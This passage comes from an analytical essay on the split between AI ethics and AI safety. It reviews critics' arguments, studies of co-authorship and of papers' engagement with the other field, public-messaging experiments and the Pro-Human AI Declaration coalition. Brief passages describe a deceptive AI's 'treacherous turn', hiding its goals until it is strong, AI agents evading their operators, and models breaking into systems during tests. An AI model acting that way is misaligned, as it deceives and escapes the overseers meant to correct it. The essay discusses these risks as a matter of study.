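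These critics included Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, whose 2021 paper about large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, was cited in the pause letter. The paper warned about biased training text, energy use and how easily people mistake fluent text for understanding. According to Silva and Oduro, it also led Google to fire Gebru. In their reply to the letter, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors supported some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but they thought that talk of powerful digital minds hid the people and companies responsible for the harm. They wanted regulators to deal with exploited workers, data taken without consent and the concentration of power.

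The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it and kept building more powerful systems. Safety researchers could take the signatures as a sign that even the builders were worried, while critics could take them as advertising.

In June 2023, a Nature editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial claimed that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*).

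### The case for putting present harms first

People who put present harms first can point to the victims. Researchers have counted the sick Black patients a hospital's algorithm passed over, so nobody has to estimate the probability of that harm. A regulator can also order a repair and check whether it worked, but no one can check in the same way whether a policy has prevented extinction.

El Louadi (2025) makes a recent version of the distraction argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He expects talk of superintelligence to do three kinds of damage. Governments would devote money and attention to rules for systems that do not exist. The largest companies would present themselves as the only people competent to keep AI safe, and so escape antitrust and privacy law. The public would come to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

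El Louadi also argues that today's models are "narrow, statistically trained artefacts". That claim was already doubtful in November 2025, and it became much harder to defend after Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. But his argument about companies doesn't depend on it, because firms could exploit fear of superintelligence whether or not the fear was justified.

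Bristow and colleagues list several ways companies benefit. Warnings about extinction make a product sound powerful, which attracts investors and staff. Burdensome rules can shut out smaller competitors. A company can also call for regulation of future machines while avoiding questions about copyright, privacy and the wages of the people who label its data. News organisations benefit too, because the story is dramatic.

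These are good reasons to examine what companies say, but a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it. The argument is also much weaker against academics and campaigners who have no AI product to sell.

Critics also ask who decides what counts as a danger to humanity. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that safety researchers are mostly highly educated white men from affluent backgrounds. Such a group could sincerely try to protect everyone and still overlook harms its own members are unlikely to suffer.

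### The case for acting early on catastrophic risk

Price's slogan "big bang, low bar" means that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. Emergency room doctors, for example, examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack does far more harm than a false alarm.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the risk at about one in 100.

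Price concludes that people who dismiss extinction risk bear a much heavier burden of proof than people who raise it. Several leading AI researchers had raised it, and he thinks Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to be sure these researchers were wrong.

Häggström adds that a capable system with harmful goals would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, a scenario Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". Waiting for a serious accident before writing rules, as governments have done with cars and medicines, might therefore fail. He also points out that the best-known forecast of 2020 put transformative AI about three decades away, while by 2024 many estimates were below ten years, so he wants to drop the phrase "long-term risk". He sees little need to appeal to distant generations when the people in danger may include everyone now alive.

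Extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. By contrast, the manufacturer of the hospital algorithm was able to fix it, though too late for any patient who had died without the extra care.

Price's rule settles less than he suggests. It gives people a reason not to ignore a risk, but a government can't use it to decide how to divide its budget between that risk and a harm that is certain. Price accepts that money and time are limited, and recommends that one inclusive community study both the risk and the harm. He also considers the objection that his rule would forbid almost anything if someone told a frightening enough story about it, and answers that experts' estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny. This will not persuade a critic who thinks he is consulting the wrong experts.

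### Does one concern crowd out the other?

Häggström treats the claim that extinction risk distracts from present harms as a claim about quantities. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 70 on present harms and 30 on extinction. If extinction coverage doubles and the total stays the same, coverage of present harms falls to 40 articles. But if fear of extinction makes editors more interested in AI generally, the total might rise to 150, which would leave 90 articles on present harms. Either could happen, so we need evidence to know which does.

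The limited evidence so far does not show that AI safety has drawn attention or funding away from AI ethics. Häggström cites a review by Grunewald of several measures of attention and funding, which found that AI ethics gained during 2023, after the open letters. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same period, so the letters may not have caused the gain. Silva and Oduro's figures for ten large conferences also show ethics research growing alongside safety research. AI safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while AI ethics stayed at roughly 5% to 7% and grew from 318 papers to 1,213. Nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without the rise of safety, and conference papers are weak evidence about funding or lawmakers' time.

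The claim could also be true in some settings and false in others. Newspapers can print more articles about AI, but a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose which bill to discuss. The experiments covered in the next section test only whether a message about one problem weakens an individual reader's concern about the other.

Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He says he writes from the safety side, and ignoring the other side's concerns can also be a way of dismissing them. Bristow and colleagues record complaints that safety researchers have treated bias as a "pet issue" and gloated over their own press coverage. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about harms such as biometric surveillance and replied that once everyone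 is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

The quarrel extends to how people are quoted. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told Rolling Stone that he considered digital intelligence replacing humanity a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres of cutting the second part in a 2024 paper. Silva and Oduro print the same shortened version in 2026. The cut makes Hinton sound much more dismissive of bias than he was.

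### Was there ever one field to divide?

Bender objected in July 2023 to journalists' talk of a "schism", because the word implies that something was once whole. She thought the two lines of work had always been separate, and she regarded only one as scholarship. The history in *Mind the Gap!* supports her first point, since the fields had different founders, methods and questions from the start. It does not support her low opinion of safety research, which has to be judged on the quality of the research itself.

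Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. If she is right, AI ethics and AI safety may not share a subject. Researchers could still ask whether a particular program follows its instructions or treats applicants fairly, whether or not they call it AI.

Bristow and colleagues also object that two camps are too few. People disagree about whether anyone can measure intelligence, whether developers should publish their models, and how far companies can choose the direction of the technology. Their answers to one question do not reliably predict their answers to the others. Security specialists, open-source developers and people in poorer countries often fit neither camp. Bristow and colleagues warn that stereotypes of the two camps could become self-fulfilling as people pick a side. They considered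 the subject so sensitive that they withheld several references and the names of everyone who commented on their drafts.

They may have overcorrected. After rejecting the binary, they still describe large, real differences between the two communities. Their belief that progress in one field probably counts as progress in the other is too optimistic, as the example of the landlord's program showed.

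Häggström adds a third camp, the accelerationists, who think too much caution is the main danger. At a debate in Toronto in June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the AI ethics researcher Melanie Mitchell debated Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. The teams might have been different if the subject had been whether to regulate AI companies. Häggström sees ethics and safety as natural allies against accelerationists. Torres instead groups safety researchers with accelerationists, because many in both camps hope that superintelligence will eventually transform human life for the better.

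### Facts, values, remedies and trust

The arguments between the two communities mix several kinds of disagreement, and evidence can settle only some of them.

| Kind of disagreement | Example | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Could AI systems escape human control in the next few decades? | Tests of what systems can do and how they behave when people try to stop them |
| Values | Should help go first to people who are already worst off, or wherever it prevents the most expected harm? | Moral argument, or a compromise that funds both |
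| Remedies | Should developers be free to publish their models' weights? | Evidence of misuse and of who benefits from open models |
| Trust | Do warnings about extinction mainly serve AI companies? | Disclosure of funding, and a record of acting on the other side's concerns |

Bristow and colleagues suspect that the factual disagreement about the probability of uncontrollable AI underlies many of the others. Someone who considers the danger negligible will wonder why intelligent people keep talking about it, and may conclude that they are foolish or paid to do so, while someone who considers it serious may see people who dismiss it as reckless.

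People who agree on the facts may still disagree about priorities because their values differ. Suppose everyone agrees that one programme would certainly save 1,000 patients whom hospitals now neglect, and that another, at the same cost, would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the second saves 8,000 lives on average, though it will almost certainly save nobody. Someone who maximises expected lives saved would choose the second, but someone who gives priority to people suffering injustice now could reasonably choose the first without disputing any of these invented numbers.

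Some disagreements about remedies are easier to resolve. In the dispute over open weights, for example, letting approved outsiders test a model under supervision would give each side part of what it wants, though the developer or a regulator would still decide who is approved.

Distrust is harder to remove because much of it concerns where ideas came from. Gebru and Torres trace the safety movement's ideas about intelligence to eugenics, and Silva and Oduro build on that history. Häggström calls their method "grievance archaeology". The origins of an idea can be a reason to ask whose interests the movement's plans for the future would serve, but they cannot show whether people will be able to control a powerful AI system. Bristow and colleagues suggest separating the general aim of making AI safe from particular visions of what superintelligence should do for humanity. A critic could then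 reject the visions and still support research into control.

### How often researchers work together

*Mind the Gap!* measures who writes papers with whom. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. They counted a paper as purely safety or purely ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed if they came from both. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed.

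They then mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers. In 83.1% of collaborations, both authors belonged to the same field, well above the figure of about half that would be expected if people in two groups of roughly equal size chose their partners at random.

The 83.1% figure probably makes the fields look more separate than they are, because the same keyword method classed 51% of the authors in the network as mixed, and the figure doesn't count them as a separate group. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stayed within the field. By their definition, those two percentages are consistent with 83.1% overall only if the count includes no collaborations with mixed authors, so they must have either left these authors out or assigned each of them to one side.

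Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and 58.0% of these chains ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. They conclude that communication between the fields depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. A few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, so most of the dependence has little to do with the division between ethics and safety.

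Another of their results is better evidence of a gap. Chains of co-authors connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. Neither figure counts people who read and use each other's work without writing together. The study also left out journals and preprints, and it didn't compare these two fields with other neighbouring fields, where specialists may also collaborate mostly with their own colleagues.

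### How often papers engage with the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how papers in each field treat the other. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences, laboratories and individual researchers' websites, so their sample included some of the preprints that Roytburg and Miller missed. They used a language model to give each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions and one for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They counted a score of 3 or 4 as high.

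| Category | Engagement | Combination of concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The first row contains 95.4% of the papers whose full text was available. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scores cannot detect a refusal. A paper on how to recognise corrupted images falls into this category because racial justice is outside its topic. The category also includes papers that mention the other field in passing, which make up 21% of all ethics papers and 34% of all safety papers. So it would be wrong to say that 95.4% of researchers ignore or reject the other community.

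The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and at first their agreement with the model was only moderate, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then read the model's explanations for the disputed scores and changed some of their own. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but their scores were no longer independent of the model's.

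Open confrontation was rare in both fields, but it was more than four times as common in ethics papers (1.48%) as in safety papers (0.34%), which gives Häggström's impression some support. One such ethics paper argued that fears about losing control of AI assume that the technology works, when many deployed systems do not. Safety papers were more likely to mention ethical concerns alongside safety concerns without engaging with ethics researchers' arguments. Both patterns could frustrate researchers in the other field.

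### Whose harm safety papers mention

Silva and Oduro examined which people appear in safety research. Among the 2,182 safety papers they identified, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. None of the 91 papers on evaluating harm and trustworthiness made race a substantial topic. More than half of the race-focused papers appeared at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of the papers in the study.

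Their definitions produce part of this result. They classified a paper on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem, so most papers about race could not have counted as safety. They acknowledge this and provide another measure that avoids the problem. Of 254 race-focused papers from both fields, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Language models sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the study missed any discussion of race later in a paper. When two models disagreed, one researcher alone reviewed the case.

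Drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, Silva and Oduro argue that Western thought has long treated wealthy white people as if they were the whole of humanity. They conclude that researchers call a harm a catastrophe or a bias depending on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Their counts are consistent with this conclusion but cannot establish it. A more mundane explanation, which would leave Black users no better protected, is that safety researchers prefer problems they can measure on a computer. About 94% of the safety researchers' papers relied on automated metrics and about 1% studied people, so the researchers had few occasions to name any community.

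The same data also fit poorly with how the safety field describes itself, since only the 28 papers mentioned earlier dealt mainly with catastrophic dangers. The number of safety papers is therefore poor evidence that a focus on catastrophic risk has drawn research away from present harms, at least at these conferences.

### Shared problems without shared priorities

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish three possible meanings of bridging the fields: working on the same problems, building closer institutional ties and friendships, and reconciling moral and political outlooks. Their study provides evidence only about the first. They doubt that the other two are always possible or even desirable, because two independent communities may notice different things. Confrontation can also be useful when one side's assumptions need challenging.

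Both fields question whether tests of AI measure what they are meant to. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers found that a method meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may instead detect whether the sentence contains a "not". Both fields would benefit from a common standard for evidence and from research on safeguards that conflict, such as filters that reduce toxic language but also flag marginalised groups' speech as toxic.

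The fields also overlap on human values. About a third of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. Safety researchers contribute methods for training a model on people's judgements, and ethics researchers ask whose judgements it should learn from. But none of the 59 bridging papers is about making systems robust against attack, compared with about a fifth of the disengaged papers. Only six papers across the three smaller categories consider how AI systems that are safe individually could fail together.

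Joint institutions also exist, though they are young. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds a conference for both communities, where Roytburg and Miller presented their study. They observe that even its call for papers lists safety and ethics as separate tracks. Researchers from different camps have also signed letters together, including a call for companies to protect independent evaluators from legal action and account bans. NVIDIA's framework for dangerous AI, unlike most companies' frameworks, includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", with such cases going to an ethics committee.

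The two sides can work together without agreeing about what matters most. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher might build a tool that shows which information a model used to reach a decision. She wants to help rejected loan applicants appeal, and he wants to catch models that hide their intentions. The tool serves both purposes, so they can publish it as equal partners. If they then had money for only one more project, each would probably choose the one that served their own aim. A campaigner could honestly cite their paper as evidence that the fields have research in common, but not that ethics researchers have come to share the fear of extinction.

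## What people conclude from messages about each kind of risk

Several research groups have tested messages about AI on the public. Some asked whether warnings about extinction make readers care less about present harms, and others asked which harms would get people to sign a petition. Campaigners often cite one kind of result as if it were the other. Neither kind of result shows whether readers understand how a present harm could lead to a catastrophe.

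### Concern, belief, action and understanding

A nurse who reads a leaflet about mass unemployment and human extinction might become more concerned about extinction, think it more likely, or be willing to sign the petition on the back. She might also understand how the writer thinks unemployment could lead to extinction.

Any of these can happen without the others. Many people are very concerned about nuclear war but think it unlikely. The nurse could sign because she is angry about redundancies at her hospital, without reading the part about extinction. She could also understand the whole argument and reject it. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, the best ways to change attitudes were not the best ways to get signatures, so findings about one outcome may not hold for another.

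### Whether extinction headlines distract readers

The most direct test of the distraction claim is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data so they could not change them to fit the results.

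Each participant in the main groups saw five headlines with a few lines of text. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group.

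| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 Americans) | Study 2 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Study 3 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

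An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. A dash means the article gives no such result for that study.

The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only result that supports the distraction claim comes from Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale.

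That result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold after the correction, at 0.051. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and if none of the effects had been real, three or four would still have passed an uncorrected test by chance. They ran Study 3 partly to check the result, and the fall did not reappear. Study 3 included no British participants, though, so it doesn't rule out an effect that exists only in Britain.

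The evidence that warnings about extinction increase concern about present harms is just as weak. In Study 1, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. In Study 3, the effect was smaller and no longer significant after the correction, and on a ten-point version of the same question it was indistinguishable from zero. So the experiments give no consistent evidence that these warnings either weaken or strengthen concern about present harms.

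Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the potential impact of the two about equally. This is a little surprising, since human extinction would presumably have a greater impact than harms such as biased hiring. Participants may have been reluctant to give a high impact rating to something they didn't expect to happen.

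### Separate worries can still have a connection

Hoes and Gilardi also ran a factor analysis, a method for finding which answers tend to rise and fall together. Existential and immediate risks "load onto different factors", so people's answers formed two groups. Someone's rating of the danger of misinformation would predict their view of job loss better than their view of extinction.

Campaigners who want to connect the two kinds of risk can't assume that the public already sees them as one problem. But the analysis doesn't show that people think the risks are unconnected. Someone might rate heavy drinking and car crashes very differently as dangers and still know that drinking leads to crashes. Researchers have to ask people about a connection to learn what they believe about it.

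A campaigner who talks about job loss to make people worry about extinction is relying on the reverse of the effect in the table. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group headlines about immediate risks, but the results they discuss in the text are about the effects of the existential headlines. Even if the headlines about immediate risks had raised fear of extinction, the reason would be unclear. Readers might have worked out how immediate risks could lead to extinction, or a run of bad news might have made them more pessimistic about AI in general.

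### Why headlines cannot settle where money and laws go

The experiments have a limitation that matters particularly for the distraction claim. Participants answered questions about present harms after reading about extinction, and the questions reminded them of those harms. People who read an article about superintelligence in ordinary life don't normally get that reminder. They might stop thinking about bias for a week and still rate it as a serious problem when asked.

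Critics of AI safety also worry about institutions, whose priorities can change without any change in public opinion. If a foundation moved a $10 million grant from research on hiring discrimination to research on AI takeover, the discrimination researchers would lose that funding even if the public remained just as worried about discrimination.

Grunewald found that attention to AI ethics and funding for it grew in 2023. This analysis is more relevant here than any headline experiment, but it is harder to interpret because nobody assigned the open letters at random. A better test would follow individual funders and committees. If foundations that began funding work on extinction then cut their grants for present harms more than similar foundations did, that would be evidence of diversion. Without such a comparison, it goes too far to say that Hoes and Gilardi disproved the distraction claim.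 They tested individual readers who had just seen five headlines and found no consistent distraction.

### Which harms make people willing to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tested more directly what makes people willing to act. In March 2026 it ran a randomised, preregistered trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. According to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), the lab tested 11 arguments, on subjects including environmental damage, job loss, algorithmic bias, surveillance and extinction. Environmental damage made people most willing to act. Job loss had much less effect, although people mention it most often without prompting, and extinction had the least.

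*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology entrepreneur, reports that environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

The post doesn't explain how the lab calculated the index, but a score of 100 can't mean that everyone acted. Suppose the index sets the strongest argument's effect at 100 and measures the others against it. If 25% of people would sign a petition anyway, the environmental argument might raise this to 30% and the extinction argument to 25.7%. Or the two arguments might raise it to 45% and 27.8%. Both pairs would give scores of 100 and 14, but the difference between the arguments would matter far more to a campaigner in the second case.

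More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study, according to the post. A signature is better evidence than a promise to act, but the overall figure doesn't show which argument produced the signatures. The order of the middle scores is also uncertain. If each person read only one argument, about 300 people read each, which is too few to draw firm conclusions from small differences.

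Anger was the emotion most closely associated with willingness to act, ahead of fear and anxiety. But the trial assigned people to arguments, not emotions, so this doesn't show that campaigners can get people to act by making them angry. People who were already inclined to act may have been quicker to get angry.

The post also compares the trial with events outside it. PauseAI's largest protest, held in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania collected more than 1,800 signatures. This comparison is weak because signing a petition takes far less time than going to a march, and the Pennsylvania residents were opposing a specific project that local officials could refuse.

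That last difference may matter more than the harm itself. Waging Nonviolence points out that every data centre needs a planning application, a zoning decision and a water permit, so opponents know whom to pressure and when. A worker who fears that AI will take her job in three years has no similar decision to influence.

In one reported result, people who read about the use of AI in war became more worried about extinction than people who read about extinction itself. People already know how war kills, so reading about it may have shown them how AI could cause mass death, which a bare warning of extinction doesn't do. If so, explaining how extinction could happen would help campaigners get people to take it seriously. But war is much closer to mass death than job loss or bias is, so this result gives little reason to expect that reading about those harms would also make people more worried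 about extinction.

The trial also suggests that a message can be effective at mobilising people even when its link to catastrophe is weak. The environmental argument scored highest, but companies would still train the same AI models in cleaner data centres. A campaign that chose its message by this index would start from one of the present harms least connected with losing control of AI.

### Why job loss did better in an earlier test

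*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans that tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Messages about job loss did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Messages about existential risk did worst, behind those about inequality and mental health.

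The survey used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Each person saw each message about three times. Forcing a choice prevents people from giving everything a high score, and the results show how much stronger one message is than another. But they measure each message only against the others in the test, so one message would have ranked first even if none of them would have got anyone to act.

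With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also lower a theme's score considerably. Mental health did poorly largely because of "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning that people chose the other two as best about as often as worst. Trippenbach and colleagues still conclude that the theme matters more than the wording. Their own example is a reason for some caution about that conclusion and about the low score for existential risk.

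The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Environmental damage, the most effective argument in the British trial, wasn't one of the six American themes, so the American study didn't compare it with jobs. In the British trial, job loss still scored about four times as high as extinction. Both studies found that messages about jobs work better than messages about extinction.

The studies differ on whether job loss is a strong message or only a better one than extinction, probably largely because they asked different questions. Trippenbach and colleagues had people compare messages and judge which were compelling. Social Change Lab assigned people an argument and then measured their willingness to act. People often misjudge what will motivate them. In a study of climate campaigning described in LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people said that gentle, polite messages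 would motivate them, but when the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones that told people what to do worked better.

Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups fit this explanation. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. British polling adds another possible reason. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that seven in ten people in the UK worry about AI's economic effects and six in ten expect it to eliminate more jobs than it creates, but somewhat fewer worry about their own jobs. Someone can expect AI to hurt the economy without seeing anything they personally should do about it.

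The countries and dates also differed, so we can't attribute the contrast to method alone. For instance, Americans who lose their jobs may also lose health insurance, which would make job loss more frightening in the US than in Britain.

### Explanations that the message tests did not check

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction fail. People avoid thinking about their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so rapid progress in AI sounds unrealistic. And they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience.

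Their survey didn't test any of these. A person who picks the extinction message as the least compelling of four may find it too upsetting or may think it is false. This matters to a campaigner because a gentler message might help with the first problem, but only a better argument or evidence would help with the second.

Nuclear weapons are an awkward case for the theory. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success in raising public concern. They reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That explains why nuclear war seemed closer to people's lives than an AI takeover does, but not why fear of death failed to put audiences off, since nuclear war is at least as deadly a subject. The problem with messages about extinction from AI may therefore be that people can't picture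 how it would happen, which would also fit the British result about warfare.

### The interests of the people who ran the tests

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. In their paper, they openly aim to mobilise the public, and they argue that talking about everyday worries can create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks, including catastrophic ones. They therefore hoped to find subjects that would work better than extinction, and they reported finding two. The next section considers whether a campaign that chooses its subject this way is manipulating people.

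Social Change Lab had mixed interests. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised results that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. The lab's founder had worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, its director had been head of policy and advocacy at Oxfam, and its recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund. Waging Nonviolence reports that this fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, and the article urges other foundations to support such campaigns early.

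A finding that environmental damage moves people most is therefore convenient for some of the lab's supporters, though the low score for extinction is less so for the AI safety campaigns the lab set out to help. Preregistration also limits how far researchers can adjust their analysis to suit a sponsor. These interests are still a reason to look closely at how each group chose and worded its messages, since a well-written paragraph about water shortages could easily move people more than a clumsy one about superintelligence.

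### How many people fear for human survival

Extinction can be a weak message even though many people tell pollsters they fear it, because people can worry about extinction and still worry more about other things. In the 2026 poll that Giella reported, about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk of extinction. But according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI.

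Poll results depend heavily on how the question is asked. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. It estimated that 9% would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons. The gap between this 9% and the later American figure doesn't show that fear of AI grew sevenfold in two years, because the polls covered different countries and only one mentioned AI in the question. They also asked about different things, since people can consider AI a moderate risk without ranking it among the three biggest.

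Even figures from one organisation can conflict. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the Seismic Foundation found that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the foundation's research, among other polls, to claim that this concern has held steady at around 60%. The questions probably differed, and a campaigner should find out how before quoting either number.

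These polls measure concern or belief. The pollsters didn't ask people why AI might destroy humanity, or whether today's job losses are connected to that risk. If two people answer "moderate risk", one may be thinking of a robot uprising and the other of a nuclear launch ordered by mistake.

### Testing whether people understand the link

A message can mobilise people without teaching them how two risks are connected. In the tests above, researchers counted choices, ratings and signatures, none of which requires understanding the connection.

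*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) measured people's understanding of a more basic subject, what AI is. Researchers gave people different definitions of AI and compared their answers before and afterwards. The methods supplement reports that 21% of participants said their understanding had changed. The two best definitions made people more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less focused on AI as something sentient or conscious. FrameWorks Institute also refined its messages in six group discussions with 36 people, which can show how people reason together but not how common that reasoning is.

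The institute wants to help people see how designers could reduce bias, and a definition of AI based on patterns in data suits that purpose well. It might be less useful for explaining misalignment. An AI agent doesn't need to be conscious to evade its operators, but a reader who has just learned that AI only finds patterns may not expect it to act at all.

Researchers could adapt this approach to test a link directly, such as the one from job loss to gradual disempowerment. Suppose they randomly gave each of 5,000 adults one of five leaflets, all the same length and ending with the same real petition for limits on the most powerful AI models. The results below are invented.

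| Leaflet | Signed the petition | Could explain the link |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated subject | 10% | 3% |
| Job loss only | 16% | 4% |
| Disempowerment only | 12% | 5% |
| Both, with no explanation of the link | 20% | 5% |
| Both, with the link explained | 18% | 35% |

A campaign that judged its leaflets only by signatures would choose the one that mentions both problems without explaining how they are linked. People who read that leaflet would know hardly more about the link than people who had read only about job loss.

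To measure understanding, the researchers could ask people to explain in their own words how job loss might reduce their influence over the government, and have graders score the answers without knowing who had read which leaflet. They could then ask about cases the leaflets didn't mention, such as whether the danger would disappear if the government paid every unemployed person a full wage, or if every AI system obeyed its owner. According to the argument, the answer to both is no, because neither change would make the government need people again. Someone who rejects the argument could still answer correctly, so the questions would measure understanding separately from agreement.

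The researchers should also check whether readers draw conclusions that the leaflets don't support. If readers of the unexplained version were more likely than the control group to say that layoffs prove AI will resist being switched off, the leaflet would have misled them even if every sentence in it were true.

Finally, the researchers could tell half of the people who signed that the campaign's main aim was to prevent extinction and that the petition would not protect jobs, and then let them withdraw their signatures. Some people would withdraw even without the explanation, so the other half should get only the offer to withdraw. The difference between the two groups' withdrawal rates would show what share of signatures had depended on a misunderstanding.

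## What campaigns and coalitions should disclose

A campaign could run an experiment to learn how many of its signatures depend on a misunderstanding, or it could just state its main aim at the top of the petition. Stating a main aim is harder for a coalition, because its members may have different ones. For example, unions, religious organisations, parents' groups and organisations that fear human extinction all signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

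### Who signed the declaration

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, hosted the New Orleans meeting that produced the declaration in January 2026. About 90 political, community and thought leaders attended. According to a press report excerpted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room.

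According to the declaration's website, 313 organisations and 908 people have signed. Unions such as the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed, as did the Congress of Christian Leaders, the parents' group Parents RISE!, and two groups that campaign against extinction risk, PauseAI and ControlAI. The list repeats several organisations and includes small businesses such as a travel agency, so the names are more informative than the total.

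Joann Bogard and Malo Bourgon both signed a call for human control of AI, but probably for very different reasons. Bogard lost her 15-year-old son to a "choking challenge" that spread on social media, and she wants laws that hold technology companies responsible for unsafe products. Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

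### A list of principles with a story in front

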